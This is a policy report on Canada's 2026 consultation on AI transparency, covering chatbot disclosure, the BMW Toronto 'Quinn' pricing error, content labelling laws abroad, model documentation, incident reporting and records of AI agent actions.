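One view is that companies should have to disclose AI when people could mistake it for a human. Another is that disclosure should depend on the stakes, with priority for areas such as health, money and employment. These tests can lead to different results. A restaurant's booking bot with a natural voice might fool the caller, but this would do little harm. Software that scores mortgage applications never speaks to applicants, so they can't mistake it for a human, but its score could determine whether a family can buy a home. Some people would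 prefer separate rules for each sector.

The argument against requiring disclosure everywhere is that it would burden businesses and teach people to ignore the notices, a problem ISED called "disclosure fatigue". Many people already dismiss cookie banners without reading them, for example. AI that sorts a company's invoices probably doesn't need a notice to customers, and neither does a chatbot that someone opens specifically to generate a picture.

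Companies that disclose their use of AI are not always clear about it. ISED found that some call their systems "virtual assistants" or refer to "built-in intelligence" without mentioning AI. They may have a reason to be vague, since advertising the use of AI can attract customers in some businesses but put them off in others, particularly where people expect privacy.

ISED suggested that, besides telling customers they are talking to AI, a meaningful notice might need to explain what the system is for, how it uses personal information and what human oversight exists. Customers may also need to know whether the company will honour what the system says, an issue that arose at a Toronto car dealership two months before the consultation.

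### Quinn and the $27,162.79 offer

In May 2026, Zack Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3 was at BMW Toronto for major repairs. He asked the dealership, where he had bought the car used in 2023, whether it would buy the car back. Someone called "Quinn" texted him and offered $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it, according to The Drive. Giacomelli asked for $28,500. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested completing the deal at 3:30 that afternoon, according to AutoSpies.

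A sales consultant then phoned to withdraw the offer. The consultant said that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay at most $20,000. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reported that the chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli owed on his loan with the price the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership restored the original offer after the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, contacted it.

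ISED used the case to illustrate how little customers can know about how reliable a chatbot's answers are. Quinn never indicated that it wasn't human. But even if it had opened with "I'm an AI assistant", Giacomelli might still have believed the price, since companies routinely use software to generate quotes. A more useful notice would have said that Quinn could not make binding offers and that staff had to approve any price.

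#### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* would have meant

The best-known Canadian decision on chatbot errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. When he claimed the difference, Air Canada refused and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

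The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer when he bought the ticket. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind Ontario courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for a dealership to blame Quinn as if the chatbot were a separate party. Giacomelli still might not have got the price he was offered, because damages for misrepresentation generally compensate people for what they lost by relying on a false statement. Moffatt had paid for a ticket. Giacomelli heard from the sales consultant soon after the offer, and the coverage doesn't indicate that he had spent money or turned down another buyer because of it.

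Giacomelli would have needed a contract to insist on $27,162.79. The UCDA, which represents used-car dealers in Ontario, argued that he didn't have one because asking for more money counts as rejecting the original offer. It also pointed out that there was no signed written contract, which it said Ontario law requires, and questioned whether a chatbot could bind a dealership to a contract at all. The last point is the weakest, because Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act allows an individual and an "electronic agent" to form a contract. The point about the counteroffer is stronger, although Giacomelli could have argued that Quinn accepted his higher price by calling it reasonable and setting a time to close the deal.

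The decision in *Moffatt* also did not depend on whether the passenger knew he was talking to a machine. Liability for wrong information is a separate issue from disclosure of AI, and a law that required only a notice might inform some customers better but weaken their claims. If Quinn had displayed a warning that it was an AI system and could make mistakes, the dealership could have argued that relying on the price was unreasonable.

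#### What the Code and the two bills would have required

The Code would have required Quinn to identify itself clearly as AI only if Quinn was an advanced generative system and the company managing it had signed the Code, which a car dealership is unlikely to do.

Bill C-34 would probably not have applied either, because its rules cover only regulated chatbots capable of a human-like relationship with the user. Even a regulated operator might not have had to give Giacomelli a notice.

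Bill C-36 might have helped Giacomelli after his conversation with Quinn. If a price offer counts as a significant enough decision, he could have asked the dealership for an explanation, which might have revealed that Quinn had used his loan balance as the price. But the bill would not have required any notice during the conversation.

The case therefore falls into a legal gap that a general disclosure rule could fill. The amended AIDA would probably have required the dealership to disclose that Quinn was an AI system, and several foreign laws now contain similar rules.

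### What other countries require

The most detailed of these is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, ten days after the consultation opened. It divides the duties between deployers and providers, who are roughly equivalent to what ISED calls developers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them clearly, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text.

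Providers do not have to give notice when it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. A chatbot with a human name that negotiates by text message would probably fail that test, so Quinn's provider would have had to build in a notice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the rule covers AI companions but not recommendation systems, because those don't hold a two-way exchange with the user.

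Deployers must put visible labels on deepfakes, even if the provider has already added an invisible mark. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor is responsible for it. A spell-check does not count as a review. For films, satire and other clearly creative works, the label must not spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

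These rules would settle most of ISED's four examples. A phone's routine photo processing would probably count as standard editing, which needs no mark. The journalist's rewritten article would need no visible label if an editor took responsibility for it. The designer's photograph would need a visible label if it had become a deepfake, that is, if it falsely appeared authentic. The generator that made the backing track would have to mark its output, but listeners would not necessarily see a label on the song.

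The EU rules do not require people to label AI content they make for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a deepfake made as a joke. The rules do cover people who regularly make money from an activity. That would include many professional scammers, though they are the least likely to comply.

Shortly before its AI transparency rules took effect, the EU gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The delay did not apply to new systems, chatbot notices or visible labels. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

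Companies also had little time with the final guidance. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June. The guidelines followed on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the code generally calls for several layers of marking. This makes sense because metadata and watermarks fail in different ways. ISED noted that the drafters had removed or simplified some requirements after complaints that compliance was burdensome.

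California has separate laws for the two topics. Its AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. The legislature delayed the act from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

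A California law on companion chatbots requires a notice when a reasonable person could believe they were talking to a human, but it excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. An older California law bans using bots online to encourage a sale by deceiving people about the bot's artificial identity. This law is closer to the Quinn case, but it applies only if there is intent to mislead. ISED also listed broader disclosure rules in Colorado and Maine for AI systems that interact with consumers.

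South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label the output, with a clear notice for realistic fakes. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $30,000, might not deter a large company.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to more parties. Companies that generate content must add metadata and, in many cases, visible labels. Users who post synthetic content must declare it. Platforms check for the metadata and tell viewers whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be, depending on the evidence. Unlike a simple "AI" label, these categories reflect the uncertainty of detection. But the metadata must also identify the service provider and include a reference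 number for the content, which makes the privacy concern that ISED raised especially serious in a country with extensive censorship.

| Jurisdiction | AI-generated content | Chatbots | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers mark output; deployers visibly label deepfakes and some text | Notice from the first interaction unless AI is obvious | August 2026; marking by existing systems from December 2026 |
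| California | Large providers embed hidden disclosures and offer visible ones, except for text | Notice for companion chatbots that could pass as human; ban on some deceptive sales bots | Companion law from January 2026; content law from August 2026 |
| South Korea | Providers label output, with clear notice for realistic fakes | Advance notice that a product uses generative AI | January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
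| China | Providers, users and platforms all have labelling duties | Conspicuous labels on services that simulate human conversation | Conversation rule from 2023; current labelling rules from September 2025 |
| Canada (Bill C-34, proposed) | Regulated platforms label realistic synthetic audio and images | Regulated chatbots limit the risk of posing as human | Not in force |

The EU rules also apply to providers outside Europe if people use their systems' output there, so some Canadian companies already have to comply. If Canada accepted the same marks, those companies would have little extra to do. Most of the new cost would fall on companies that sell only in Canada, which is relevant to ISED's question about small businesses.

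Canada can use foreign rules as drafting models, but ISED observed that most were recent and that there was still little evidence on whether they had improved people's ability to identify AI-generated content. When the consultation closed on 23 September, the EU's labelling and chatbot rules had applied for seven weeks, and generative systems already on the European market did not have to mark their output for another ten.

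## July 2026: the questions on AI system information, serious incidents and AI agents

Labels and chatbot notices show people that AI is present. The other three topics in ISED's discussion paper concern information that companies have and the public mostly doesn't: how a company built a system and where it fails, what has gone wrong with it, and what an AI agent did on someone's behalf.

### When users don't know a system's limits

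Two products that run on similar AI models can differ greatly in reliability. A general chatbot may answer a legal question from patterns in training data that ends at a certain date, while a specialized legal tool may first search a database of real cases. ISED was concerned that users may not know which kind of product they have or when they need to check its answers.

Its example was a review of court and tribunal decisions on CanLII, a Canadian legal database. The review found 132 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 in which at least one party had cited a case that did not exist. In 96 of them, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had made up the case.

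The numbers have kept rising. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) put the total at 138 decisions by 13 April, and *Inconsistent consequences* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 151 by early June. These counts include only the fakes that judges noticed and wrote about.

In 82 percent of the decisions that National Magazine counted, the person who cited the fake case had no lawyer. Few of these people would have read a technical document about their chatbot, and many had probably already seen a general warning that AI can make mistakes. A notice beside each citation showing whether the tool had checked it against a legal database would have helped them more. So far the people penalized have been those who filed the fake cases, including a lawyer who had to pay $17,550 personally. National Magazine argued that the legal system had not yet asked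 AI companies why their products invent cases.

Detailed documentation is more useful to organizations. A legal clinic that wants to offer clients a research tool needs to know where the tool's answers come from, how often they are wrong and on what kinds of question. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) expected that better information would help businesses check third-party AI products before buying them, but would also create more compliance work for the vendors.

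### What developers publish

Many leading developers publish model cards, which now usually cover appropriate uses as well as capabilities and limits. Many also publish system cards, which describe how a finished product behaves, including the safeguards around the model. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage serious risks. The legal clinic might consult a model card to see how often a model makes up facts. A safety framework might cover what the developer would do if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

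No common standard governs these documents. Developers choose what to report and how, so buyers often can't compare two models. Outsiders have verified little of the information, and the cards have become long and technical. A standard template would make comparison easier, though one template may not suit both a chatbot and a medical imaging system.

Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people in several countries for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). Only 28 percent of ordinary users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of people who build AI products. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform and personal networks, so the percentages don't describe the general public. But one would expect this gap when engineers write most of the documents for other engineers.

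The latest broad measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the company discloses how much data it used for training. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion and let the companies respond before finalizing the scores. The average was about 41 out of 100.

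| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Canada's Cohere, one of the first signatories of the 2023 Code, was among those that declined. The index covers models that are now well over a year old, such as Claude 4 and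 OpenAI's o3.

Companies disclosed least about how they made their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less out of 34 on this part of the index, while Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

A newer audit suggests that this has not improved, at least among models that anyone can download. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to the documentation for 41 releases available by August 2026. An AI model scored the documentation first, and both authors then checked every result. Most releases made the model available but gave limited access to the data and code behind it. These averaged 5.19 out of 24, while fully open releases averaged 16.07.

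The audit also compared successive releases from the same developer. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in only six. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave each source's share of the training data, but it described the data for later versions only in general terms. Only two of the 41 releases gave an adequate breakdown of training data by language, so a Quebec company could rarely find out how much French a model was trained on.

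No federal law in Canada requires developers to publish any of this, and the Code's commitments on the subject apply only to companies that sign it.

### Training data and trade secrets

A novelist who suspects that a developer copied her book needs evidence before she can negotiate a licence or bring a strong claim, but the developer holds it. A court can order the developer to hand over records, usually only after she has sued. Suing is more realistic for a large publisher than for one writer.

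Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this information private. The choice and mix of data affect how well a model works, so a complete list could help competitors. Listing everything may be impractical when a dataset contains billions of web pages. But secrecy also protects companies from copyright claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, which Wan and colleagues cite as an example of continuing litigation.

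Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must follow a template from the European AI Office and name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10 percent by amount of content. The list would probably include a national newspaper's website but not a poet's small personal site, and neither the newspaper nor the poet would learn which of their works the developer had copied.

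Article 53 also requires providers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, with an exemption for some open-source models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

A standard list of requirements can also help buyers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, checks each model's documentation against requirements from the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Canadian departments could make similar checks when they buy AI.

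Canada could accept the EU summary as it stands, but it would have to go further to help individual creators. One option is a search tool that lets people check whether a specific work was in the training data. Another is to give confidential access to the data to an independent auditor, who could check for them. Both would reveal less to competitors than a full public list, but they would require developers to keep searchable records, and an auditor would need funding and technical staff.

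### Which incidents Canada already hears about

Documentation describes how a developer expects a system to behave, while incident reports show how it failed in use. ISED wants information about failures early enough for governments and companies to prevent the same ones elsewhere.

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from two databases. Volunteers and others submit cases to the AI Incident Database, where an editor reviews them. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, fills its database by using language models to find incidents in news articles. The first method produces better entries and the second covers more events, but both depend on someone making the incident public. Neither database could have listed OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

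Canada already requires companies to report incidents involving some products. The manufacturer of a medical device must report within 10 days if an incident led to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. It has 30 days if the incident did not cause such harm but could if it happened again. Companies that sell consumer products have two days to send Health Canada initial information about a dangerous incident or defect. Separate rules cover aircraft, ships, pipelines and trains.

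These rules depend on the type of product, so they leave gaps for AI. The manufacturer of a licensed diagnostic program may have to report a missed tumour, but the developer of a general chatbot that makes the same mistake probably doesn't, because the chatbot isn't a licensed medical device. Software that wrongly rejects thousands of rental applications falls outside all of these schemes, and Bill C-8 would extend reporting only to cyber security incidents at designated operators.

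### Where to set the threshold

ISED asked how to define a serious AI incident. A rule limited to deaths and major injuries would be easy to apply but would exclude the rental software, which does moderate harm to many people. If the rule covered every harmful error, the regulator would receive more reports of bad chatbot answers than it could handle.

Canadian privacy law offers a middle option. Under PIPEDA, companies must report a data breach if it creates a "real risk of significant harm" to an individual. The test applies across industries, covers harm to finances and reputation as well as physical injury, and can be met before any harm occurs. An AI rule could use similar wording and add a trigger for smaller harms that affect many people.

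Near misses are harder to define. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose and a nurse notices in time. Other hospitals could learn as much from that incident as from a fatal one. A duty to report near misses would be useful if it covered errors that came from the software and could happen again, but much less useful if it covered every corrected suggestion. The government could require immediate reports of the worst incidents and ask for periodic totals of the rest.

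The hospital example also shows why it is difficult to decide who should report. The hospital, as deployer, would see the dangerous recommendation first, but the developer would be better placed to find the cause and fix it for every customer. If only developers had to report, the government would hear about a failure only when a customer had complained. It might receive reports from 50 hospitals without learning that the failures had the same cause if the duty fell only on deployers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require deployers to inform the provider first and then the authorities.

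### Why companies stay silent

Reporting an incident creates a record that victims, regulators and journalists could use against the company, while a company that stays silent may never face a claim, especially if the people it harmed don't know that AI was involved. A badly designed reporting duty could discourage companies from investigating, because they can't report incidents they haven't found. The amended AIDA's duty to investigate suspected harm would have helped counter this.

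ISED pointed to aviation as an industry that has made reporting safer for those who do it. The best-known program is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who crosses a runway without permission, for example, can send NASA a confidential report. NASA removes the pilot's name and other identifying details, then shares the lesson with the industry. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within 10 days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. Canada's Transportation Safety Board runs its own confidential program, SECURITAS.

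The pilot gets protection, and the industry learns about a confusing runway before two planes collide on it. It also helps that NASA doesn't regulate pilots and can't punish them.

AI differs from aviation in several ways that would make this harder to copy:

- The US program mainly protects individuals from their regulator. An AI company may worry more about lawsuits from people it has harmed, and shielding it from those would take away the victims' remedy.
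- Aviation's voluntary reports supplement mandatory accident reporting and independent investigations, and the protection for pilots doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. AI has no equivalent system for the worst cases, so a purely voluntary program could miss them.
- Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without a name is reasonably anonymous. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a description of an unusual failure might reveal which one was responsible.
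- A near collision is obvious to everyone in the cockpit. People may not notice for months that a hiring program is rejecting qualified applicants.

Canada could still borrow part of the model by requiring reports of the most serious incidents and keeping a confidential, voluntary channel for near misses. A narrow protection could stop the government from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. Employees could also report through the voluntary channel. California protects some AI workers who report dangers, but ISED did not ask about whistleblowers.

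### When to disclose

A regulator may need to know about a problem before the public does. In January 2025, security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that many Canadian organizations use. They told Microsoft, which fixed it, and the public learned about it only in June. A law requiring public disclosure within 15 days might have alerted attackers while organizations were still exposed.

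The government could require a prompt confidential report and postpone publication until a fix is available. But a company could then keep a problem secret indefinitely by delaying the fix, so the law would also need to set a final publication date or let the regulator set one.

### What AI agents record

Agents create a different kind of uncertainty because the person responsible for an action may not have known about it. ISED noted that people may not know what permissions they have given an agent, whether a human is still in control, or how to undo the agent's actions. Agents can also misinterpret instructions, misuse their tools, or be manipulated by scammers.

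Businesses can already buy software that logs what their agents do. A typical log might show that an agent opened a customer's file at 10:02, looked up the refund policy and issued an $80 refund. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing a common format for recording these steps across different companies' systems. Some outside firms also test agents against published security standards before businesses deploy them. These services are mainly for organizations, and a consumer who uses a shopping agent may have no access to its log.

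Canada has no law specifically on AI agents. Consumer protection law and ordinary negligence still apply, and the *Moffatt* decision suggests that a company can't avoid liability by blaming its software. But some companies say users are responsible when an agent doesn't do as they asked. Miller Thomson thought reliable records of what an agent did, when, and under whose authority might become increasingly important.

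### Twelve packages instead of one

In ISED's example, a consumer tells an agent to buy a household item every month without asking her to confirm each order. She wants one package of twelve, but the agent orders twelve packages. If a package costs $15, she pays $180 instead of $15.

Responsibility could lie with the consumer, the business operating the agent, the developer of the agent or, though ISED didn't mention it, the shop. The following records would help to settle what happened:

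| Record | What it would show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Her original instruction and settings | What she asked for, and any spending limit she set | The agent's operator |
| The product listing as the agent received it | Whether it was clear that one unit contained twelve items | The shop, and the operator if it kept a copy |
| The order the agent sent | Whether the agent or the shop's system entered a quantity of twelve | The operator and the shop |
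| The software version and the operator's settings | Whether an update or a configuration error caused the mistake | The operator and the developer |
| Confirmations and alerts | Who could have caught the mistake, and when | The shop and the operator |

If she wrote "one pack of twelve" and the listing was clear, but the agent ordered twelve packs, the agent made the mistake. She then has a good argument that its operator should refund her. The operator might in turn have a claim against the developer if the same version made similar mistakes for other customers. If the agent ordered one pack and the shop's system recorded twelve, the shop is at fault. If she typed "twelve packs" by accident, she probably bears the loss unless the shop accepts a return.

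The records establish what happened, but contracts and consumer law determine who pays. The operator's terms might put the risk on the user, and a court would then have to decide whether that was fair. The operator also holds most of the evidence in a dispute about its own product. Few people would hire a lawyer over $165. A right to a readable copy of the log would therefore help this consumer more than a detailed technical record that only an expert could obtain, although a $30 spending limit would have prevented the problem.

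EU law would not help her much either. A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants generally have to prove the defect, but courts can presume one in certain circumstances, for example if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. This gives operators a reason to keep good logs. ISED overstated the presumption when it described the directive as treating products as defective unless the provider shows otherwise. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so a consumer who had only overspent could not use it.

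### Identity credentials and chains of custody

The records become harder to assemble when several agents are involved. The consumer's agent might request the best offer from a price-comparison agent, which might then place the order through the shop's sales agent. Each company's log would cover only its part of the transaction.

A chain of custody would connect them. At each handover, the agents would record, under a shared transaction number, what instruction they passed on, who authorized it and when. An investigator could then find where one package became twelve. Digital signatures would let investigators detect whether a company had changed its records afterwards.

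The investigator would also need to know whose agents they were. An identity credential is a digital certificate that a shop can check before accepting an order. It could show which company operates the agent, which customer it acts for and how much it may spend. The shop could then reject an impostor or an order above the limit.

Credentials and detailed logs also create privacy risks, because together they could record everything a person's agent has bought, read or booked. It is also unclear who would issue credentials to people who run their own agents with open-source software such as OpenClaw. If shops accepted only agents from approved companies, these people might be shut out, and large technology companies would gain another advantage.

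Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance for now. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit what agents can access, keep people accountable for them and monitor what they do. It sets no thresholds, reporting deadlines or fines. ISED considered activity logs and credentials for agents too immature for it to judge whether government action would add anything to the industry's own work. Canada could fund work on standards and test them in its own purchasing before deciding whether to impose a rule on private companies.

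### What foreign laws already require

The EU and two US states have gone furthest in regulating the developers of the most advanced models. Whether their rules cover a developer depends partly on how much computation was used to train its model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times as high.

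California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings described its approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. In 2024, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required shutdown mechanisms and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

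Under SB 53, all developers above the computing threshold must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law, according to California Legislature records. The attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

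California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover the rental software or the hospital's dosing error. It probably would not cover a chatbot that helped someone plan a shooting either, because the law's catastrophic risks are dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems acting without human oversight.

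The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health and certain violations of fundamental rights. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Those that have signed the EU's voluntary code for these models accept fixed deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

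| Regime | Who has to comply | Information to publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | All providers; incident duty only above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates the model | Summary of training content | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
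| EU, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers in areas such as hiring and credit | Instructions for deployers, rather than the public | Up to 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | Main rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Model information; safety frameworks from large developers | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
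| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Singapore, AI agents | Any organization that chooses to follow the guidance | None required | None | Voluntary, since January 2026 |

### What a Canadian rule would add

A Canadian duty to publish safety frameworks would add little for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already publish theirs online. Its main benefit would be to let a Canadian regulator penalize a company that ignored its own framework.

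Incident reporting would change more. California's reports are confidential and go to a state agency, so the Canadian government has no guaranteed way to learn about an incident that affects Canadians. Canada could require companies to send it a copy of any report they file abroad about a model available here. This would take little extra work, but Canada would be relying on California's narrow definition of an incident and the EU's broader one. A separate Canadian definition could capture more of the harms that matter here, but companies would have to assess each incident under another definition while trying to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

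Canadian rules would add the most for companies that these laws don't reach. A Toronto firm that sells hiring software only in Canada, for example, is too small for the US laws and outside the scope of the EU's. The firm may also know more than OpenAI about how its software treats Canadian job applicants. A rule limited to frontier developers would miss this firm, while a broader one would raise the same concern about small businesses as a labelling rule.

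## August to October 2026: what respondents asked for

ISED's survey was anonymous, so the public knows the answers mainly from respondents who published their own. Geist posted a submission on 23 September. The digital rights group OpenMedia (2026) sent ISED its comments the same day and published a summary on 5 October. The Canadian Bar Association (CBA), which represents lawyers, set out its recommendations on 22 October in CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026).

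Published submissions are not a representative sample. Campaign groups have a reason to publicize their views, while someone who spent ten minutes on the survey leaves no public trace. The submissions also don't necessarily reflect the views of everyone in the groups behind them. The CBA's recommendations came from two of its sections, on privacy and access law and on intellectual property. OpenMedia drew partly on 3,020 responses from its community to a survey it ran in August 2025. Those people probably shared many of the group's concerns already, and they answered almost a year before ISED wrote its questions.

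ISED could give a fuller picture by releasing the answers with its summary, as it did after the 2025 strategy consultation. Scassa noted that the 2025 release allowed Geist to challenge the official account of that consultation, and argued that releasing the data promptly should become standard government practice.

### Does Canada need an AI Transparency Act?

Geist recommended a new statute, an AI Transparency Act, with three pillars:

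1. AI companies would have to publish their safety and escalation policies.
2. They would have to disclose which works are in their training data.
3. They would have to report every year on demands for user data from governments and law enforcement.

The first pillar responds to Tumbler Ridge. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), an opening statement to the House industry committee in March, Geist said it "should not take a meeting with company executives" to learn when OpenAI bans users or reports them to the police. OpenAI already had such a policy and could easily have published it.

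People who read a detailed policy could learn how to avoid detection. A law could deal with this by requiring companies to publish their criteria for calling the police while letting them keep their detection methods confidential. It would also have to specify what a policy must cover, because otherwise a company could comply with a page of generalities. Bill C-34 would do part of this through the safety plans of regulated chatbots, but an AI Transparency Act could also cover companies outside that bill, such as the maker of an image generator.

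The third pillar concerns what the state learns from AI companies. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and police can seek those conversations with a court order. An annual report could show how many demands for user data a company received, how many it complied with and how many accounts they affected. Readers could then see whether such demands were rare or routine without learning who was under investigation. Some Canadian telecommunications companies have voluntarily published similar reports since 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures. A law would make these reports compulsory and the numbers easier to compare. None of ISED's five topics directly covers such reporting.

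An act built on these pillars would be much narrower than AIDA. Companies would have to disclose what they do, but they would not have to test their systems or reduce risks, and Parliament would not have to decide which systems are high-impact. That might make the act easier to pass, but a company could publish a poor safety policy and follow it without breaking any rule.

#### The case for relying on other tools

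People who oppose a new statute can point to existing laws such as the Competition Act, which prohibits materially misleading claims made to promote a product. A company that advertised a strict safety policy and ignored it might already face penalties under the Act. But the Act doesn't require companies to publish a safety policy, so a company that says nothing about its safety practices takes less legal risk than one that describes them, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

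A voluntary code can be updated faster than a statute, and it lets the government test a disclosure format before imposing it on everyone. But the more a company has to hide, the less reason it has to sign. Standards have a similar weakness, since they could make two companies' reports comparable only if both companies chose to write one.

Canada could also wait for larger countries to act first. When AIDA was still before Parliament, Sookman (2024) recommended a "wait-and-see approach" in which Canada would follow influential trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom. This would spare companies a uniquely Canadian rule in a fairly small market. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for frontier developers, so following American practice could now mean passing a statute. Copying those laws would not achieve everything Geist wants, because they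 focus on catastrophic risks and would not have required OpenAI to publish its policy on calling the police.

The CBA's position falls between these two. It wants clearer rules on liability, record-keeping and data protection, along with compatible international standards, guidance, procurement requirements, research funding and public education. Some of this would need legislation, since guidance can't force an unwilling company to keep records. But Parliament could, for example, add a record-keeping rule to a privacy bill without passing a separate AI act.

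#### Is disclosure enough?

OpenMedia wanted more than disclosure. It asked for "ex-ante" regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, with tiers for different levels of risk and a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative AI behaviour. ICLMG, a coalition of 45 organizations that includes unions, had also favoured risk tiers in its *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It made that submission in March to the rival consultation that critics of the government's strategy process had set up.

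OpenMedia mainly argued that disclosure helps people make informed decisions only if they have meaningful choices. It pointed to Canada's concentrated telecommunications market and warned that AI was developing in the same way. If every large landlord in a city screened applicants with the same program, for example, a notice would tell a prospective tenant about it, but she would still have to go through it to rent an apartment. OpenMedia therefore wanted people to be able to refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human.

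These rights would cost landlords more than a notice. If applicants could refuse AI screening, landlords would have to run a second, manual process for anyone who asked. A right to appeal would probably be easier to introduce because it would require staff only when an applicant objected to a result. Both rights would be of little use to applicants who didn't know about the program, so even OpenMedia's stronger rights depend on disclosure.

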